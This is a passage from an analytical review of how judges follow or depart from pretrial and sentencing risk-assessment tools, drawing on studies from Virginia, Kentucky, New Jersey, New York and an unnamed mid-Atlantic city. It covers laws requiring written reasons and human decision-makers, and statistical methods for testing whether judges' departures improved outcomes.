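Judges who followed release recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate. Yet Anwar and colleagues found no difference in reoffending between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, counting both those released and those detained. Jailed people have less opportunity to commit new crimes, so the more lenient judges' defendants would be expected to reoffend more. Perhaps the additional people those judges released posed little risk. Detention may also have made some of the other judges' defendants more likely to offend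 later, an effect that Bechtel and colleagues report from earlier research.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that if low-following judges followed the recommendations more often, they could release more people without harming public safety. This is a plausible inference about averages if the two groups of judges received similar cases, but it does not show which of a judge's departures were mistakes. A low-following judge may have had good grounds for one in five refusals to release someone and poor grounds for the rest.

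### Who benefits and who loses

Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention shrank as judges followed the tool more often. That will not happen with every tool. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a Virginia sentencing tool that recommends alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. Among defendants facing the same recommended sentence, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get the low-risk label. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges always following the tool, they found that racial disparities might have grown slightly, though this result changed with the assumptions.

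Virginia's judges followed 44% of the recommendations for an alternative sentence. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare those under 23 from jail or prison than older ones. They were also more lenient toward women and unemployed people. Among defendants without the low-risk label, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white ones.

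The leniency toward young people was probably deliberate. The tool added 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 it added for five or more previous incarcerations as an adult. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. In the simulation, full compliance raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with a rise of 4 percentage points after the tool was introduced. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. An alignment rate would count each lenient decision for a high-risk 20-year-old as a failure to follow the tool, even if the judge understood the risk.

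### Whether judges keep using the tool

Virginia judges appear to have used the state's risk tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac tested its influence by comparing people just inside the low-risk cut-off with people just outside it, much as Albright did in Kentucky. When the tool was new, those just inside got sentences about 23% shorter. The difference soon shrank, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Riley notes that pretrial tools' effects on release have also shrunk elsewhere, sometimes within months.

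Virginia's alignment rate declined much less. In the early years judges gave alternative sentences to 45% to 50% of low-risk defendants, and by 2017 the share was still 35% to 40%. The tool's recommendation had little or no measurable effect on judges by then, so they would presumably have given many of these defendants alternative sentences without it. A court that wants to know whether judges use a tool should therefore not only count agreements but also look for a jump in judges' decisions at the cut-off, as Stevenson and Doleac did.

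Judges' accounts suggest that their use of risk assessment was uneven from the start. Garrett and Monahan describe it as highly variable in *Judging Risk*. In a statewide survey cited by Stevenson and Doleac, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and one judge compared using it to going to psychics.

### The danger of a target

Alignment rates can show that judges treat similar cases differently, that a court's departures are mostly harsh or mostly lenient, and that departures benefit one racial group more than another. They cannot show whether a particular departure was right, which requires evidence about what happened afterward or what would have happened otherwise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little research on when departures improve decisions and when they make them worse.

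Setting a target for every judge, such as 80% alignment, could lead judges to jail more people. In the county Bechtel and colleagues studied, judges followed 4,499 of the 8,486 recommendations and would have had to follow 6,789 to reach that target. Even if they had accepted every recommendation to release, they would have been 1,938 short, and they could have made up the difference only by jailing 1,938 people whom they had released.

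Separate targets for release and detention recommendations would avoid that result, but they would still discourage judges from using what they know. Suppose a tool recommends against releasing a woman because she has two recent warrants, and her lawyer shows the judge hospital records proving she was in surgery on one date and in intensive care on the other. The judge should probably release her. But a judge who is below the target has a reason to detain her, and can cite the tool if anyone complains. The judge might also save departures for cases likely to attract publicity, whether or not those are the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong.

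Officials can also raise the rate of agreement without changing any judge's decisions, by making the recommendations match what judges already do. Kentucky's legislature could have done this by choosing a cut-off of 4 points, which matched existing practice. An agency that measures its success by how often judges agree with it has an incentive to recommend whatever they already prefer.

Since 2009, Virginia's formal evaluation of judges for reappointment by the legislature has included how often they comply with the state's sentencing guidelines. For low-risk defendants, however, both the ordinary jail or prison term and the recommended alternative count as compliant, so a judge could reject every recommendation for an alternative sentence and still have a perfect compliance record.

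An unusual departure rate is useful mainly as a reason to ask questions. If a judge follows 35% of release recommendations and colleagues with similar cases follow 65%, the chief judge can pull a sample of the departures and ask about each one. The judge may have a good reason for some, such as a defendant's announced plan to flee, and no reason for others.

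## Written reasons, appeals and laws that require a human decision

Months later, a judge may remember little about a hearing that lasted a few minutes, so some states require judges to write down their reasons at the time. For such a rule to work, judges have to know which decisions it covers and what they must write. Someone also has to read the reasons, and there must be consequences when they are missing or inadequate.

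Some reasons are much easier to check than others. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin gives an example of a good one. A man has missed two hearings, which count against him in the tool, but the judge releases him because he "now has a job and a car" and had neither when he missed them. A reviewer can ask for a payslip and compare the dates. The reason also explains why the tool might be wrong about this man, since its data include the missed hearings but not the job or the car. A judge who writes only "flight risk" gives a reviewer nothing to check, because the phrase restates the conclusion and could apply to anyone.

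### What three states require

New Jersey has the clearest duty to give reasons. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2021), a judge who issues a release order contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the order. This duty also covers release conditions, so a judge who adds electronic monitoring that the assessment did not recommend must explain why. Another section, New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), requires written findings and reasons in every detention order, whether or not the judge followed the recommendation. Neither section requires written reasons when a judge releases someone on the recommended terms.

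In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, Judge Sabatino (2017) describes an early failure to comply. In January 2017, the month the law took effect, prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault a child who lived nearby. The Public Safety Assessment gave him the lowest possible score for missing court, the second lowest for new arrests, and no violence flag. The recommendation was still against release. His lawyers argued that the charge had automatically triggered the recommendation, but the appeals court did not decide whether it had.

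The trial judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring, citing his ties to the area and his job prospects, but did not explain why the recommendation was wrong. The appeals court ordered a written explanation, and two days later the judge supplied one that still did not mention the recommendation. The appeals court sent the case back, partly because of this omission and partly because the judge had barely discussed the man's juvenile record. Sabatino wrote that judges must explain a departure even from an automatic recommendation. He added that appeals courts generally give no deference to a judge who only lists the evidence and announces a result.

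That June, the Supreme Court of New Jersey also sent a case back to get a missing explanation, in *State v. Baker* (2017). So a New Jersey judge who omits the reasons can have the case sent back. The two cases are weak evidence of how often judges comply, though, because a higher court only notices a missing reason if someone appeals.

Kentucky's duty to give written reasons is narrower. The release rule for low- and moderate-risk defendants in the Kentucky Revised Statutes does not require them from every judge who declines to follow it. Under the same section, people in jail earn a credit of $100 a day toward their bail, and a judge who refuses to release someone on that credit must explain why in a written order. A similar duty in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2012) applies to judges who deny release for some drug charges.

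The state's Supreme Court went further in 2013 and required judges to give written reasons when they set cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Garrett and Monahan report that some judges wrote only "flight risk" or "danger." A 2015 bill in the Kentucky Legislature would have required reasons "specific to the defendant" in the drug cases. The state's main release statute still had no such requirement in January 2025.

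Virginia judges must give reasons for departing from the sentencing guidelines, but refusing a low-risk defendant an alternative to jail counts as compliance. Judges therefore don't have to explain these refusals, and the forms don't record why they refuse. In the 2016 fiscal year, about 1,000 of 8,443 eligible cases had no completed risk form on file, and so no recorded risk score. Those cases were more likely than others to involve a written plea agreement and paperwork prepared by a prosecutor.

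### What Virginia's judges did and said

Garrett and Monahan took those figures from the state sentencing commission's records, which they used to study how judges sentenced people convicted of drug and property crimes. The tool rated 3,396 of these people as low risk. Judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of this group, compared with 23% of those rated higher risk. The rate for low-risk defendants ranged from 7% to 85% across judges.

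Some of that range is luck. The average judge sentenced only about 21 low-risk defendants that year. If every judge had the same 42% chance of granting an alternative, most judges' rates would still have fallen between about 20% and 65%. Luck matters less for the state's 31 judicial circuits, which averaged about 110 low-risk defendants each. Their rates still ranged from 22% to 67%, so where a person was sentenced probably affected their chance of getting an alternative.

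To find out why, Garrett and Monahan mailed an anonymous survey to all 161 of the state's felony trial judges in late 2017, and 85 replied. About eight in ten thought that sentences for these crimes should take account of the risk of reoffending. But seven in ten rated the local alternatives to jail, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three quarters said that having more of them would change their sentences. One judge wrote that getting a first mental health appointment took 13 weeks. The sentencing data support these answers, since judges used alternatives more in places with more treatment. A judge who often rejects the tool's recommendation may therefore accept its prediction but lack adequate alternatives to jail.

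Garrett and Monahan also asked judges about a rule requiring a written reason whenever they refuse an alternative to a low-risk defendant. Six in ten thought it would lead to more alternative sentences, but two thirds opposed it. Several complained about the time it would take, which one put at three to ten minutes per sentencing. This objection seems weak, because judges refused alternatives to 1,963 low-risk defendants that year, or about 12 per judge. Even at ten minutes each, the average judge would spend about two hours a year writing reasons.

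One of Garrett and Monahan's proposals is to require judges to give a convincing reason on the record, and the sentencing commission could review these reasons periodically. To save time, judges could choose from a menu of common reasons on the state's online forms. One option they suggest, that the area has no suitable community program, would be useful because the commission could check it and ask for funding. Another, that the judge believes the person's risk is higher than the tool indicates, would be little more useful than "flight risk."

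They would also present risk information more clearly, train judges better and give them feedback that accounts for the treatment available locally. In Virginia, training for new judges included only two slides about the tool, one of which said that following it was optional.

### Why appeals rarely help in time

An appeals court can correct a bail decision, but usually only if the judge made a serious mistake. Under New Jersey's standard, as Sabatino describes it, the court looks afresh at legal errors, including a failure to give adequate reasons. Otherwise it intervenes only when the trial judge abused their discretion, for example by relying on an improper factor or ignoring a relevant one. It doesn't reverse a decision just because the appeal judges would have made a different one. Without written reasons, an appeals court often can't tell which factors the judge used.

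The man in Sabatino's case waited at home for 55 days between his detention hearing and the appeals court's decision, which only sent the case back to be reconsidered. In New Jersey, a defendant whom a judge has wrongly jailed has a right to a fast appeal, but the criminal case may end first. Slobogin notes that people in jail feel pressure to plead guilty just to get out, and a plea leaves no bail decision to review.

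In many places a defendant would also have little basis for an appeal. Slobogin quotes the legal scholar Dorothy Weldon, who found that judges are "almost never required to explain" pretrial detention decisions. In Virginia, a defendant cannot appeal a sentence on the ground that the judge failed to follow the sentencing guidelines.

A lawsuit about a court's general practice avoids the timing problem because it can continue after an individual's case has ended. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled largely in favor of people who had challenged the bail system in Harris County, Texas, where judges had rejected as many as 66% of release recommendations. The court found the system unconstitutional but would not make judges write reasons, because it did not think due process required "50,000 written opinions per year." Garrett and Monahan regret that the ruling included no plan for monitoring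 judges. They also doubt that written reasons alone would have helped, since judges could have kept setting unaffordable bail and written a justification each time.

### What Loomis allows

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores, whose formula is a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing if they observe certain limits (opinion republished by California Courts, 2024).

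Wisconsin judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain what other factors support the sentence. The scores must also come with warnings, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported. Among other things, judges must be told that the company that makes the tool won't disclose how it weighs factors in the scores, that no study had checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some research had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

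These limits are hard to enforce. The court allowed a judge to consult the scores when deciding whether Loomis could live safely under supervision in the community, provided the scores did not determine the answer, but that question is nearly the same as whether to imprison him. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and an appeals court cannot test such a statement. Most defendants at sentencing have a criminal record or have committed a serious offense, and a judge can cite either as an independent factor, however much the score influenced the decision.

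Still, *Loomis* is useful because it requires judges to explain a sentence when they use a score, whereas New Jersey judges must explain a release order when they reject a recommendation. A Wisconsin judge cannot justify a sentence by pointing to COMPAS alone.

### Laws that insist on a human

Newer laws try to ensure that a person makes the decision. In 2025 Virginia passed House Bill 1642. WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) reports that its sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools." The bill he introduced defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving a tool's output. A later version barred officials from using a tool's recommendation as the "sole basis" for a decision, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence-based tool; definition, use of tool* (2025).

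The final law includes neither provision. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make the decision, and forbids anyone from making it without "the involvement of a human decision-maker." People can challenge a tool's recommendation in any way existing law permits. The section was in the code by July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. It covers any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyzes data and produces recommendations or predictions, which probably includes the state's pretrial and sentencing tools, even though they are simple points systems.

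But Virginia's judges already made these decisions themselves. A judge who followed the score in every case and considered nothing else would still comply with the law. The "sole basis" rule would at least have required a second reason. The law also doesn't require judges to record how they used a score, so a defendant who suspects that a judge relied on the score alone would struggle to prove it.

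The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more detailed. It treats AI systems as high-risk if courts use them to help interpret facts or apply the law to a case, which probably includes bail and sentencing scores. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override them. Courts must assign that oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Unlike Virginia's law, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them.

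It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple points table, because it excludes software that only applies rules people wrote. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so some courts may be using tools that don't yet have to meet them. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on facts about actual criminal activity.

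### Should the score normally bind the judge?

Slobogin wants to limit judges' discretion much more. He proposes that courts detain someone before trial only if a well-validated tool rates that person as high risk, unless there is "extremely persuasive evidence" that the tool is wrong. He would require that tools be validated on local data and re-evaluated regularly. He argues mainly that a good tool predicts better than most judges, and that judges who are free to ignore it go back to detaining too many people, as they did in Kentucky. He also thinks a published list of risk factors is easier to challenge than a judge's impressions.

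He supports this with figures from a study of 2,298 people arrested in San Francisco. The figures show the share of each group that the Public Safety Assessment and the probation department recommended detaining, and the share that judges detained.

| Group | Tool recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
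| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |

If judges had followed the tool, they would have detained far fewer people, and a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants than of white ones. The table can't show which of the extra detentions were mistakes, but judges would have trouble explaining why they detained more than five times as many Hispanic defendants as the tool recommended.

Opponents reply that a hearing exists so that a judge can consider the particular person. In *State v. Lopez Carrera*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that judges must make an individualized assessment based on each defendant's own conduct and history. Slobogin answers that judges may misread the personal stories they hear, for example by taking a hard childhood as a sign of danger or by sympathizing more readily with middle-class defendants.

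Sabatino's case is a better argument for the opponents. The man's scores were low partly because the tool ignores juvenile records, and he had spent years in juvenile confinement for a similar offense. A judge bound by the scores would have had to release him unless that history counted as an exception. Slobogin would probably allow the exception, but lawyers would then argue about exceptions in many other cases, which is much of what they do at hearings now. Kentucky judges raised the same general worry when they warned lawmakers against relying too heavily on scores, as The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges* reported.

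Slobogin's argument is also much stronger for making judges follow recommendations to release than for making them follow recommendations to detain. He argues that lengthy detention should require a risk approaching 40% to 50%, the level of certainty people often associate with a lawful arrest. Yet he cites a New Mexico study in which detaining only those with the highest score would have been a mistake 71% of the time. If only about 29% of the people with that score go on to be arrested, then by his standard the score alone would not justify detaining any of them.

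A court that adopted the proposal would also have to separate the score from the recommendation. New Jersey Courts' *Directive #08-22* explains that state law now requires pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges. No validation study supports that recommendation, so a judge bound by it would be following the legislature's view of gun crime. New Jersey would have to change its law anyway to adopt the proposal, because its Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that recommendations "do not replace judicial discretion," according to a summary from New Jersey Courts.

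### Whether explaining departures encourages deference

Even when a risk score isn't binding, a judge who must explain departures from it has a reason to avoid them, because writing an explanation takes time and gives critics something to quote. Most of the Virginia judges who answered the survey expected that requiring written reasons would change sentences. Albright's results from Kentucky are also consistent with this, though judges there may have followed the recommendations to protect themselves from political criticism. Neither study measured the effect of the writing requirement itself.

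Some deference may help when the recommendation is to release someone, because judges already have reasons to lean toward detention. Deference is more worrying when the recommendation is to detain. New Jersey partly addresses this by requiring written reasons for every detention. But its court rules also let a judge treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to overcome the usual presumption that a defendant should be released. The written reason for a detention could then be, in effect, that the tool recommended it.

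New Jersey could close this gap by borrowing from *Loomis* and requiring every detention order to cite supporting facts other than the score or recommendation. Judges would then have to explain following a recommendation to detain as fully as rejecting one. Some would use stock phrases, as judges did in Kentucky, and few defendants could appeal in time to stop them. The chief judge would need to read a sample of the orders regularly and send back any that contained no facts that could be checked.

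## Measuring whether a judge's departures were right

A judge can give a specific, checkable reason for a departure and still be wrong about the defendant. To find out whether a judge's departures usually turn out well, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the judge had followed the tool's recommendation. This is partly possible for lenient departures, because the court can see whether a person released against the tool's advice gets into trouble. It is much harder for harsh departures, because nobody learns what the jailed person would have done if released.

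### Why a low misconduct rate proves little

This gap in the data, called the selective labels problem, distorts even a statistic as simple as the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge releases. Suppose a tool sorts 100 defendants into 60 low-risk people, 10% of whom would commit misconduct if released, and 40 high-risk people, 30% of whom would. Judge Cole releases only the low-risk group, and six of the 60 commit misconduct, a rate of 10%. Judge Diaz hears an identical set of cases and releases everyone, and six low-risk and 12 high-risk people commit misconduct, a rate of 18%.

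Cole is no better than Diaz at predicting who will get into trouble. Cole's rate is much lower because Cole is stricter and jailed 40 people, 28 of whom would have done nothing wrong.

One shortcut is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac did this in their Virginia simulation, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. But judges often know things that the tool doesn't take into account. Suppose two men have the same score, and a judge releases the one whose employer came to court and jails the one who talked about leaving the state. The first man's behavior after release is a poor guide to what the second would have done.

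### A fairer comparison, step by step

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method that controls for how strict a judge is. They ask what would have happened if the judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen them only in order of risk score.

Comparing a judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate separates two reasons for departing from a recommendation. Some judges agree with the tool's ranking of who is riskiest but want a different cut-off, as Ash and Birch counties did. Their misconduct rate will match the tool's when its cut-off is set to release as many people as they do. Other judges disagree with the ranking, and their misconduct rate will be lower than the tool's if they are right and higher if they are wrong.

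The first step is to estimate what share of people in a score group would commit misconduct if judges released all of them. The researchers relied on quasi-random assignment. The court they studied assigned judges by shift, so judges who worked the same kind of shift in the same period received similar defendants. Suppose that, among people at or below a certain score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see a rate of 13%. Extending a straight line through those points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group. If a judge released everyone in the group, the researchers would not need to extend the line, because no outcomes would be missing.

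In the second step, the researchers repeat this for many cut-offs. For a judge who releases 75% of defendants, they find the score that 75% of defendants fall at or below. The estimated misconduct rate for that group is the rate the tool would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants as the judge.

The third step is a subtraction:

ΔMⱼ = Mⱼ − M(sⱼ), where M(s) = E[Y | f(X) ≤ s]

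Here Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people judge j released, and sⱼ is the cut-off at which the tool would release the same share of people. Y is 1 for someone who would commit misconduct if released and 0 for anyone else, and f(X) is the risk score, so M(s) is the share of people scoring s or lower who would commit misconduct if released. If ΔMⱼ is positive, the judge did worse than the tool. The researchers then adjust for chance and estimate what share of judges did worse.

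The method depends on three assumptions:

- Judges on the same kind of shift must receive comparable cases.
- The trend across judges must continue in a predictable way up to a release rate of 100%, including for people whom few judges release.
- Judges must be trying to do what the study measures, which is to release the people least likely to commit misconduct.

The method allows for differences in how well judges predict. Many earlier comparisons of strict and lenient judges in effect relied on the assumption that all judges predict equally well, which would have ruled out the differences this study was designed to measure.

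### A worked example

A third judge hears the same 100 cases as Cole and Diaz and releases 45 low-risk and 15 high-risk people. A judge who followed the tool and released the same number would release all 60 low-risk people.

| Group | Misconduct if released | Tool releases | Expected misconduct | Judge releases | Expected misconduct if the judge chooses at random within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
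| 60 low-risk | 10% | 60 | 6 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 40 high-risk | 30% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Total | 18% | 60 | 6 | 60 | 9 |

The judge has released 15 high-risk people instead of 15 low-risk people, which should add three cases of misconduct unless the judge has relevant information that the tool doesn't use.

If five of the 60 commit misconduct, ΔM is 8.3% minus 10%, or −1.7 percentage points, and the judge has done better than the tool. The departures were good on the whole, because the judge released high-risk people who were safer than their scores suggested, detained low-risk people who were more dangerous than theirs suggested, or both.

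If eight do, the judge did better than the nine expected from choosing at random within each group, and so seems to have some useful information. But that information was not enough to make up for the swap, and following the tool would have avoided two cases.

If ten do, the judge would have done better by choosing at random within each group, so whatever the judge was reacting to made the choices worse. Ten is still slightly better than the result of ignoring the scores, because releasing 60 of the 100 at random would lead to about 11.

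The counts depend partly on luck, which these readings leave out. Someone who released exactly the 60 low-risk people would see two to 11 cases of misconduct about 97% of the time, so 60 releases are too few to tell these three judges apart.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and some form of release for everyone else. Judges jailed 12% of the people recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

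About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they departed from it. On average, misconduct rates among the people they released were 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than they would have been if the judges had followed the tool at the same release rates. Following the scores would have prevented an estimated 300 offenses a year without jailing more people. The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release rates among people who posed the same risk.

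The study's most striking claim is that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This is also its least certain claim, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%. The misconduct rate among released people was 15.9%, but it would have been an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Oddly, these figures imply that the people judges jailed were safer on average than the people they released, and would have had a misconduct rate of roughly 9%.

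That is possible, because the tool had recommended releasing nearly three in five of the people who stayed in jail. But the result depends heavily on how the researchers extend the line to 100%. When they used a curve that follows the nearby points more closely, the estimate for everyone fell to 13.5%. That would put the misconduct rate of the people in jail at only about 2%, which is hard to believe.

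The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. In one check, the researchers extended each line only to the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed whatever most favored the judges about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool.

Judges in this city also had little chance to learn anything beyond the tool's inputs. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. In a court where both lawyers argue about each defendant, judges might do better against the same tool, or they might just hear more irrelevant information.

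### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups to see what distinguished the better ones. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool, and the stronger group contained everyone else. This definition of strong is generous, because it would include a judge with an 85% probability of doing worse than the tool.

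The two groups departed from the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. Years of experience, politics, race and gender didn't distinguish them, nor did a law degree or past work as a prosecutor. The only background that distinguished them was police work, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups seem to have differed in how they used information outside the score. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, so whatever else they were considering helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than their model. In the notation from the first section, the stronger judges were responding to U and the weaker ones mostly to ε.

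Some of this extra information was in the written reports. Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors did predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted more to other defendants' cases. Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. They can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case, and a different judge had usually released the person. Yet weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, and were down about 12 points at their lowest, according to NBER's summary. The stronger judges' rates barely changed. Across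 all the judges, the decline mainly affected nonwhite defendants, whose chance of release fell by 10 points, compared with less than one point for white defendants.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford, while the weaker group put more weight on demographic facts, especially race. The survey is small and asked only about money bail, but its results fit the court records. In those records, weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same score, and stronger judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment.

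That difference makes the results harder to interpret. If supervision and treatment reduce misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release. Some of the stronger judges' advantage may therefore come from the supervision and treatment they ordered. A court would still want to know about that advantage, but the lesson for other judges would be about setting release conditions rather than predicting misconduct.

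### What three studies of New York found

Three other studies use New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to compare judges' decisions with statistical predictions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) built their own machine-learning model to predict who would miss court. An earlier version of the paper (2017) describes how they tested the model against the judges.

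The researchers sorted judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 83% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If those stricter judges had jailed people in order of the model's predictions, all the additional people jailed would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. By jailing more people, the stricter judges reduced missed court dates by about 10%, but jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20%.

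This comparison largely avoids the selective labels problem because the most lenient judges had released the people in question, so the researchers knew what those people did afterwards. The researchers had to assume that lenient judges were no better than strict ones at using information missing from the data, and they present some evidence for this.

Their best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation in which the model decides every case. At the judges' jailing rate, the model would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. It could instead have jailed 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

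The simulation's main weakness is that it releases people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They used the outcomes of released people with similar records, which fails when judges know something the data leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues tried fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have known and got broadly similar results. But the judges had never seen this model's predictions, so the study tests how well judges rank defendants unaided. It can't show whether they would depart from the model's advice in the right cases.

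According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges tended to err by releasing high-risk people whose current charge was minor and by treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Goh and colleagues' later figures on violent felony charges are consistent with this.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the same data with a more cautious method. A judge who departs from a prediction may have different values from the researcher, or may know more. To allow for both, Rambachan tested whether any consistent cut-off, combined with any private information, could explain the judge's decisions.

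Suppose that among defendants of the same race and age group, 40% of the high-risk people a judge released missed court, while at most 25% of the low-risk people the judge jailed would have done so, based on what happened when lenient judges released most people like them. If the judge wanted to jail the riskiest people, the releases imply a cut-off of at least 40%, and the detentions imply one of at most 25%. No cut-off fits both, whatever the judge knew, so the judge must have misjudged the risk of at least one of the two groups.

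Rambachan found that at least 20% of judges make mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that replacing these judges' decisions with a statistical rule improved results where the mistakes occurred. When the rule replaced all of the judges' decisions, whether it helped depended on how one weighed jail against missed hearings. The study's main weakness is that it has to limit what judges may care about, because if a judge could value every defendant differently, any set of decisions would count as consistent and no mistake could ever be detected.

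Rambachan and Jens Ludwig explained the results for a wider audience in a 2024 University of Chicago Crime Lab report, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. They studied the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. Between 20% and 32% of them made systematic mistakes, depending on whether the test let judges' values vary with a defendant's race, age or felony charge. These judges' clearest mistakes came from not distinguishing enough between the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants. The test found no mistakes about defendants in the middle.

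This suggests that a court could use the scores without requiring judges to follow them in every case. It could ask for stronger reasons when a judge jails someone with a very low score or releases someone with a very high one, but not when the score is in between.

The report's main weakness is that its cases predate New York's 2019 change to its bail law. Rambachan and Ludwig also acknowledge that a judge who cares about something missing from the data, such as a defendant's family, could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

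The 90% from the mid-Atlantic city and the 20% from New York measure different things. Angelova and colleagues counted every judge who did worse than the tool on average, even slightly, while Rambachan counted only judges whose decisions no permitted set of values could explain. The 20% is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may also have predicted poorly.

### Can a court grade one judge this way?

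These studies all describe groups of judges, but a chief judge usually wants to know about one. If a judge releases 200 people and 15% of them commit misconduct, the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 10% to 20%. That is too wide to detect a gap of 2.4 percentage points, the average difference between judges and the tool in the mid-Atlantic city. Narrowing the interval to 2.4 points in each direction would take about 850 releases.

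The average judge in that study released about 500 people in nearly three and a half years, so the judge's rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The tool's rate is also an estimate, with its own error. Angelova and colleagues say their figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify how well each one performs, so they report shares of judges instead.

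When many judges are checked at once, some will look unusual by chance. If all 62 judges were equally good, about three would still fall outside their 95% intervals. A court that disciplined or retrained everyone outside their interval would pick out some judges who had done nothing unusual.

Luck explains only part of the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the tool's, the rate in the later cases was, on average, about 0.7 points above it. The measure can therefore help a court decide whose departures to read first, but it is too noisy to justify a penalty, at least without thousands of cases. New York's busiest judges heard that many over five years, but the judge, the law or the tool may have changed in that time.

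Grading judges this way would also change how they behave. A judge can get a difference close to zero just by releasing people in order of score, so judges worried about a bad grade could protect themselves by doing that. This would improve the decisions of judges who do worse than the tool, but it would also discourage the few who do better. If judges jailed everyone with a high score, the court could no longer learn what such people do when released, or check whether the tool was right about them.

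### Aims the measure leaves out

The method suits the mid-Atlantic city unusually well because bail judges there must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. Elsewhere, a judge may have lawful reasons to release a riskier person ahead of a safer one, and the method would count that decision as an error. For example, New York's statute requires judges to consider firearm history, so a judge there may jail someone who would have come to every hearing and release someone slightly less likely to appear.

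This approach suits sentencing even less well, because judges may also weigh how much someone is to blame, as Virginia's judges probably did with young defendants. Angelova and colleagues say their approach is hard to apply to sentencing for this reason.

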